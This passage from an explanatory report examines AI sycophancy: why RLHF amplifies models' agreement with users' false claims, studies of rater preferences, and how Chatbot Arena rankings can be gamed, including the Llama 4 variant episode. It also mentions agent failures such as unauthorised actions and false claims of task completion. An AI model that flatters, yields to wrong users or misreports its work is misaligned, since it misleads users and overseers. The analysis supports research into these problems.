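In its clearest follow-up, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, some of this improvement may come from the models learning to score well by that method. In an early test on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This is stronger evidence because it covers what people actually ask, but OpenAI calls it preliminary.

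OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standards. Users can now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor, so a developer that reduces flattery can expect to lose some approval.

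OpenAI has also developed a more realistic offline test, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The test takes past conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. Because the prompts come from real users, it can estimate how often a problem will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI checked the method by simulating a model already in use. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated rates of forms of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as concealing uncertainty, typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.5. Because the new model writes only one reply, the method can't show how a user would respond or where the conversation would lead.

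To test longer exchanges, OpenAI has language models play difficult users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models, gives the share of replies in these conversations that followed OpenAI's policies. On emotional reliance, the new Sol model scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. On self-harm, the score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which OpenAI calls a statistically significant decline. Tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses on either subject, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI released an update when results from live users looked better than those from another check. But this time it used the live tests to check for harmful responses instead of counting users' approval, and it published the worse result on launch day.

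## Where the pressure towards sycophancy comes from: the experiments

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, and that training amplifies this preference. The early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task, then looked for a cause in existing preference data, including HH-RLHF, a set of crowd workers' choices published by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful and more sycophantic.

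Later work has explained how the amplification happens, but has also raised doubts about how strongly raters prefer agreement in the first place.

### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. It multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight, exp(β × reward), and divides by Z, the average weight of the base model's answers.

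Now take any behaviour that an answer either shows (1) or doesn't show (0), such as agreeing with a user's false claim. The rate of the behaviour is the average of these ones and zeros. After training, the rate is

new rate = average of (behaviour × weight) / average weight

where both averages run over the base model's answers. Subtracting the old rate gives

change in rate = (average of (behaviour × weight) − average behaviour × average weight) / average weight

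The top line is the definition of a covariance, so

change in rate = Cov(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Z is always positive, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight under the base model, that is, when answers showing the behaviour have a higher average weight than the others. The same derivation applies to any other behaviour, such as giving long answers or using a confident tone.

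Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Only differences in score matter, so we can give corrections a score of 0. With β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of exp(0.5), or 1.65, and a correction has a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.19, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) = 0.136. The rate of agreement rises by 0.136 / 1.19 = 0.11, to 41%. With β = 4, an agreeing answer has a weight of 7.39 and the rate reaches 76%.

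The factor 0.3 × 0.7 in the covariance is the rate at which the base model agrees with the user times the rate at which it corrects them, so the change is small when the model nearly always corrects the user. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise that rate to 1.6% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 4.

At low pressure, the direction of the change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average score. At high pressure, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in twenty corrections scores 2 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average, so with β = 1 its rate rises from 30% to 47%. With β = 4, the corrections that score 2 are favoured so heavily that the rate of agreement falls from 30% to 13%. Similarly, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even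 when corrections have the higher average.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but it depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, the highest-scoring of four drafts agrees with the user unless all four are corrections. If each draft has a 70% chance of being a correction, the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

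### How biased the raters have to be

To find out when raters' choices produce such a reward gap, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction. For each pair, let P be the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Their measure of bias is

bias = average of log(P / (1 − P))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log(P / (1 − P)) is the score gap that would explain the raters' choices for that pair. If raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the average reward gap equals this bias. At low pressure, training then makes agreement more common exactly when the bias is positive.

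Raters can choose the agreeing answer more often than not and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the bias, measured in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. When raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, their choices predict what the reward model favours even less reliably, and for it to favour agreement the bias must exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's errors.

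Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as happens when a chatbot's users rate its replies. If so, having other people judge the answers should reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test this.

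One experiment tested how often reward models favour agreement. The prompts were factual questions in which the user either made a mistaken suggestion or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

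The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. They also compared a public language model before and after PPO and found it more sycophantic afterwards. Large enough shifts on a minority of prompts can produce an overall rise, but the comparison covered only one pair of models. The reward models may also have been responding partly to style, since a model told to support the user may write more warmly or assertively.

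### A penalty for agreement

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the example where agreement scores 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5 at any β. In the example with the rare excellent corrections, it is 0.72 with β = 1 and zero with β = 4, because training already reduces agreement there.

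Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all systems that agree with the false claim no more often than the base model, this correction produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the system that ordinary training would have produced. But it doesn't make the system agree less often than the base model, so a base model that agrees 30% of the time still agrees 30% of the time after training with the penalty.

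A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate from rising. They didn't test either version, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

The harder problem is knowing when to apply the penalty. Developers need a detector that recognises agreement even when an answer only implies it, and they need to know whether the user's claim is false. Training may produce answers that agree with the user in ways the detector misses. If the detector can't distinguish false claims from true ones, the penalty will train the system to argue with users who are right.

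### How much raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address the distinction between warranted and unwarranted agreement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, examined three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

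A language model graded the answers. It first extracted the user's claims and labelled each one, for example as valid, invalid, contested, or an unverifiable personal experience. It then rated the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Helping someone write a document that exaggerates their qualifications could count, even if the answer never said the exaggeration was true.

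| Share of comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

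Preferred answers tended to be more agreeable than rejected ones in all three datasets. The share of comparisons where the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share where it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. But raters often had good reason to prefer the agreeable answer. When the user made a valid factual claim, these margins rose to 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points, and preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right.

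When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets have different raters, instructions and conversations, any of which could explain these results. People in Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, so the large margin there fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, but it is weak evidence for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't generally prefer flattery, and that preference data encourage sycophancy only with particular combinations of users, claims and instructions.

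These results all depend on the grader's accuracy. In one check, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, and the grader's labels matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader labelled an answer inappropriate and the majority didn't, so its absolute rates are probably too high. It did about as well on 99 further examples labelled by experts. However, when three different language models graded the same answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they agreed with each other much less, with kappas of 0.39 to 0.52 on whether an answer agreed inappropriately and 0.29 to 0.41 on which of two answers was more agreeable. All three still rated preferred answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset.

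The people who checked the grader were researchers and experts, not the users who had received the answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field for neglecting how people perceive supposedly sycophantic answers. A user may consider an answer tactful even if the grader rates it as evasive.

### Why a small preference can still matter

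The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margins in the table are small partly because most comparisons are ties, in which both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. Ties don't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction, and in the theory, only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction contribute to the bias. In HH-RLHF, only about 15% of comparisons paired an answer that agreed inappropriately with one that didn't. The sycophantic answer won about 58% of those (8.8 wins for every 6.4 losses), compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and just over 50% in Community Alignment.

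Optimisation can greatly amplify a 58% preference for sycophantic answers. Suppose a reward model learned exactly this preference and scored sycophantic answers log(8.8/6.4), or 0.32, higher. A base model that agreed inappropriately 30% of the time would do so about 60% of the time after training with β = 4. The rate would reach 50% with the preference found in Chatbot Arena, and only 31% with the one found in Community Alignment.

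These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what would happen in practice. Sycophantic answers may win because of other qualities, such as better writing, and a reward model might learn to favour those instead. On the other hand, random grading errors would make the raters' preference look weaker than it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the three datasets, so they didn't measure the amplification directly.

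Sycophancy can also arise when raters are right to prefer agreement. If most users' claims in a dataset are true, raters will correctly prefer many answers that agree with them. A reward model that can't check the claims may learn that agreement is good in general, then reward it when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of the data before training, so that the model isn't pushed to agree when it should correct the user. They also suggest recruiting more representative raters.

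### People asking for advice about themselves

Raters may favour agreement more strongly when the conversation is about their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). A chatbot can do this while contradicting the user. For example, if someone says "I think I did something wrong", it can tell them what they want to hear by replying that they did nothing wrong.

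The 2025 preprint first compared advice from 11 language models with human advice, taken from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. On general requests for advice, it reports that the models' rate of endorsing the user's actions was "47% higher" than people's. This appears to mean percentage points, because the chart shows each model's difference from a human rate of 39%. The models' average would then be about 86%, compared with about 57% if the increase were relative. A second comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these users to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

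Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a conflict and a chatbot's response to it. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot, and each person discussed a real conflict from their past with it over eight rounds.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why people were less willing to make amends.

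The effects on people's judgement were larger in the experiment with hypothetical conflicts, but the live experiment is closer to ordinary use. In the live experiment, though, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, but not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

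The quality ratings matter most for training, because a developer who used them as a reward would have rewarded the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships. Each person rated only the one chatbot they had seen, so the ratings are more like the thumbs-up data that OpenAI partly blamed for the April 2025 update than like side-by-side comparisons. We don't know whether the same people would have chosen the sycophantic answer over a candid one if they had seen both.

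### Raters under strain

A rater's preferences may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This could happen whether or not the answers endorse a false belief, so the bias is related to sycophancy but not quite the same.

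Strain on raters could bias a reward model. Suppose 20% of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the two answers would otherwise be tied, the comforting one wins 53% of the time, which gives it a score advantage of 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias, because strain would push their answers in the same direction. Shared conditions also make raters' answers less independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters.

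These numbers are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbots' answers. The proposed audit would check whether models validate users more strongly in conversations about distress or loneliness than in neutral ones, since general training for a warm tone should affect both. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a company may deliberately make its chatbot more comforting when users are upset. A more direct test would track whether raters' choices change as they see more distressing material, but only companies with the raters' records could run it.

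### Sycophancy without biased raters

Preference data may not be the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. They distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins, one of which is giving up a stated answer when the user objects. Base models rarely did this, but every version with later training did, and later training includes training to imitate written answers as well as training on preferences. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely.

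This fits the theory only in part. If a base model hardly ever gives in to the user, a moderate reward gap makes little difference, as in the example where 1% became 7%. Strong optimisation could still make the behaviour common. But the model may first have learned it by imitation, for example if the written answers rarely contradicted the user, and preference training may then have amplified it.

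Written instructions to an AI judge can have a similar effect without any human choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy, supportiveness and courtesy. They didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

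They chose 20 qualities that an earlier test had linked to sycophancy and wrote two rubrics for each, one that emphasised the quality and one that rewarded its opposite. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately with each rubric, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

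After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a quality agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The average difference grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, when it was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. But a model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasising a quality added only about two points more than ordinary training did. The researchers had also picked qualities likely to cause trouble. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

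The experiment therefore shows that careless rubrics can cause sycophancy, but not how often they do so in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A chatbot can be friendly without misleading anyone, but developers may have to reward it separately for correcting users.

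### What the chatbot knows about the user

The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured involved no training. Many chatbots add a profile of the user, or earlier conversations, to the text the model reads before it answers. The researchers tested how this affects 14 existing models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama.

The experiment used 3,298 messages written in the voices of 953 invented people, each message designed to get a chatbot to agree with a doubtful claim. In one, a student with three days until the deadline had built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic and asked whether the approach was right. Each model answered every message under 13 conditions, which included being given the person's own profile, someone else's profile, or no profile.

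A one-paragraph profile of the person who wrote the message, placed directly before it, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to something in the match between the profile and the message, not just to the presence of personal information.

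A long earlier conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while earlier conversations containing personal material raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different person. The profile had a weaker effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. With a technical conversation in between, inappropriate agreement was 2.42 points higher than with no personal context.

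The effects would probably be smaller with real users, because the invented people express their preferences more clearly and consistently than most real people do, and the researchers wrote the messages to suit their profiles. Each model gave only one reply, so the test couldn't show whether agreement builds up over a conversation. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the answers, including its own.

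Because the profile is added after training, a developer could reduce its effect without collecting new preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction. To leave them out, the system would have to recognise such questions before answering, which is hard when the user states a mistake as fact.

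## Chatbot Arena: public votes as a target for developers

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public compares chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer it side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. The site uses the votes to produce a public ranking. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became a company called LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

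### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. In this fit, a tie counts as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote counts double, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. The site then converts the scores to a scale like the one used for chess players:

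chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If A's rating is 10 points higher than B's, A has a 51.4% chance of winning. The chance rises to 64% at 100 points and 91% at 400. A difference of 1 between two reward-model scores would be about 174 points on this scale.

The leading models are often so close that a few votes decide which comes first. Huang and colleagues found that removing two particular votes from a set of 57,477 from the site moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The version that moved up had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets matter more than ordinary losses because a vote pulls harder on a rating when its result is less expected. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent (0.95 against 0.5).

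The researchers found the two votes by searching for the most influential ones, so removing two at random would almost never change the order. The result mainly shows that the two versions were practically tied. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top-ranked team. MT-bench, which uses 80 designed questions and expert raters, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. But it covered only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead.

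Huang and colleagues also cite studies of unreliable votes. A few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks, and replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move a model by up to five places.

### How a ranking shapes models

Votes can influence a model even if its developer never trains on them. Late in development, a company often has several candidate versions that do well on different tasks. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a clear lead on the site can settle which one the company releases. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers, with voters in place of the reward model. It favours whatever voters like, which may include length, formatting and, to a small extent, agreement with the user. Developers also have a strong incentive to please voters. Willison (2025)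 notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

### Publishing only the best result

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that the site let developers test several unreleased versions under invented names and publish the score of only one. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 if the site's separate ranking for image understanding is included. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

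Publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version's rating will be about 20 points too high on average. It would appear to beat an equally good model 53% of the time. The expected error is 6 points with two versions and 15 with ten.

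A standard error of 10 points is realistic. The standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, assuming evenly matched opponents with known ratings and ignoring ties, so about 1,200 votes would bring it to 10. When Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same Cohere model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two scores for the same model would then typically differ by about 11 points, so a difference of 17 isn't surprising.

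In its reply, Arena also noted that the two scores agree within their margins of error. But selective publication is misleading because of this same random variation. The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above would give 14 points for 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, and less if many votes were ties. Arena's figure is therefore plausible for the effect of luck alone.

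The effect of luck on the winning version's score shrinks as new votes arrive. If the version keeps its 1,200 test votes and receives 1,200 new ones, the expected error falls from 20 points to 10. After 10,800 new votes, it falls to 2.

Real differences between versions don't fade. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner would be expected to score about 45 points above the average version, with 36 of those points real and 9 due to luck. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The 36 points show that the site's voters prefer this version, but it may not be more accurate, or better for people who use it differently. A competitor that tests only one version can't choose the best of several.

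Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that Cohere had tested nine versions in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test multiple versions.

### Unequal access to prompts and votes

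Developers whose models take part in battles can also collect the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. One reason is that the site shows some models more often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% in Singh and colleagues' figures when fully open-source models are included.

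The prompts are useful to developers partly because some recur. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. To measure the advantage of having this data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of data from the site. They tested the models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

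| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score didn't improve, so much of the gain may be specific to the kind of questions visitors ask. Arena objected that a language model had judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's rating would rise with human voters.

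### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranked model was different from the one Meta had released. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction because he had missed that Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version".

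LMArena, as the company was then called, said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

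Meta said it experimented with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models. The model's full name on the site also included the word "Experimental". But people choosing a model to download would reasonably have assumed that the score applied to the version they could download.

The released model wasn't especially weak. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two rankings cover different models, so places in them aren't directly comparable. We don't know how much of the experimental version's advantage came from training it to please voters and how much from choosing the best of the 27 versions Meta had tested.

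### What style control can correct

Visitors' taste for long, formatted answers was already a known problem. In August 2024, the site's researchers introduced style control, a method that tries to separate the effect of an answer's appearance from the effect of its content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, report that the ranking changed once they controlled for length and formatting. The method adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, it would be

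log-odds that A wins = score(A) − score(B) + c × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The fit estimates c and the scores together, and the ranking uses only the scores. Similar terms account for formatting features such as headings and lists.

Suppose model X gives a longer answer than model Y in 80% of their battles and an equally long one in the rest. X wins 64% of the battles when its answer is longer and 50% when the lengths are equal. Overall it wins 61%, which would normally give it a lead of about 79 points. Style control attributes the whole advantage to length and gives the two models the same rating.

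Style control only works for features that somebody has measured. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, so in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they added emojis and sentiment to the controls. Flattery and a confident tone can still raise a rating if the measured features don't capture them. Style control also doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so mistakes that voters miss don't lower a model's rating.

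Style control may also correct too much. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary step, style control may attribute some of the step's effect on votes to length. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with sentiment control, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better ones. A controlled experiment could separate the effects of style and content by presenting the same content in different styles, but ordinary votes can't do so reliably.

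The effect of style also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for its ranking of web-search models in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

Style is unlikely to explain the whole ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of 240,000 votes, found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. However, experts may share some of the visitors' taste in style.

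### Rules and standing in 2026

Arena has changed several of its rules since the two disputes. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to frequently seen pairings and strengthened a filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In September it added a filter for users with anomalous voting patterns. If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena now also marks its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

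Arena's rules in force in October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a model ranked before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

Developers can still test several versions privately and release only the one they prefer. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck on the released version's score, but not the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developer, so a company that tests more versions can collect more data. Outsiders can check the published ranking with Arena's open-source code and the portion of votes it releases, but they can't see the scores of withdrawn versions.

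Arena now sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). LMArena promised to stay neutral when it went from research project to company, but its income now depends partly on the developers it judges.

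Arena has also started to rank models on more than votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, tracks what happens when models carry out longer tasks, including how often users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures can be misleading too. Until the end of September, Agent Arena's "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit.

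## Community Alignment: pooling the preferences of people who disagree

Chatbot Arena combines many people's votes into one rating for each model. Developers do something similar when they train one reward model on many raters' comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats all the raters as if they shared the same scores. If the raters want different things, the fit still produces a single ranking. Community Alignment is a public dataset that a team based mostly at Meta built to record such disagreements. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

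### Writing answers that people can disagree about

Raters can reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort or a secular reply. If all the candidate answers are secular, the ratings won't show which they prefer.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first measured the size of this problem. They surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked one of four answers. For most prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values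 (economic and physical security) to self-expression. On these prompts, choices varied widely within every country but differed little between countries.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covers only 41% of people's preference scores. GPT-4o classified the answers, and was 80 to 91% accurate on answers that the researchers had labelled themselves.

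Developers usually draw each candidate answer independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. Only 15% of sets of four such answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, since having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60% of sets contained at least one traditional answer and 53% contained at least one survival-oriented answer.

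They tested the method on prompts from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. PRISM had an unusually broad group of participants, with 1,500 people from 75 countries discussing their values with 21 language models. But those models wrote their opening answers independently. In the test, GPT-4o replaced the rater and always chose the answer closer to a given value. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with imitation and then DPO beat its original version on that value.

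| Value that the judge favoured | One model, answers drawn independently | PRISM's 21 models | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

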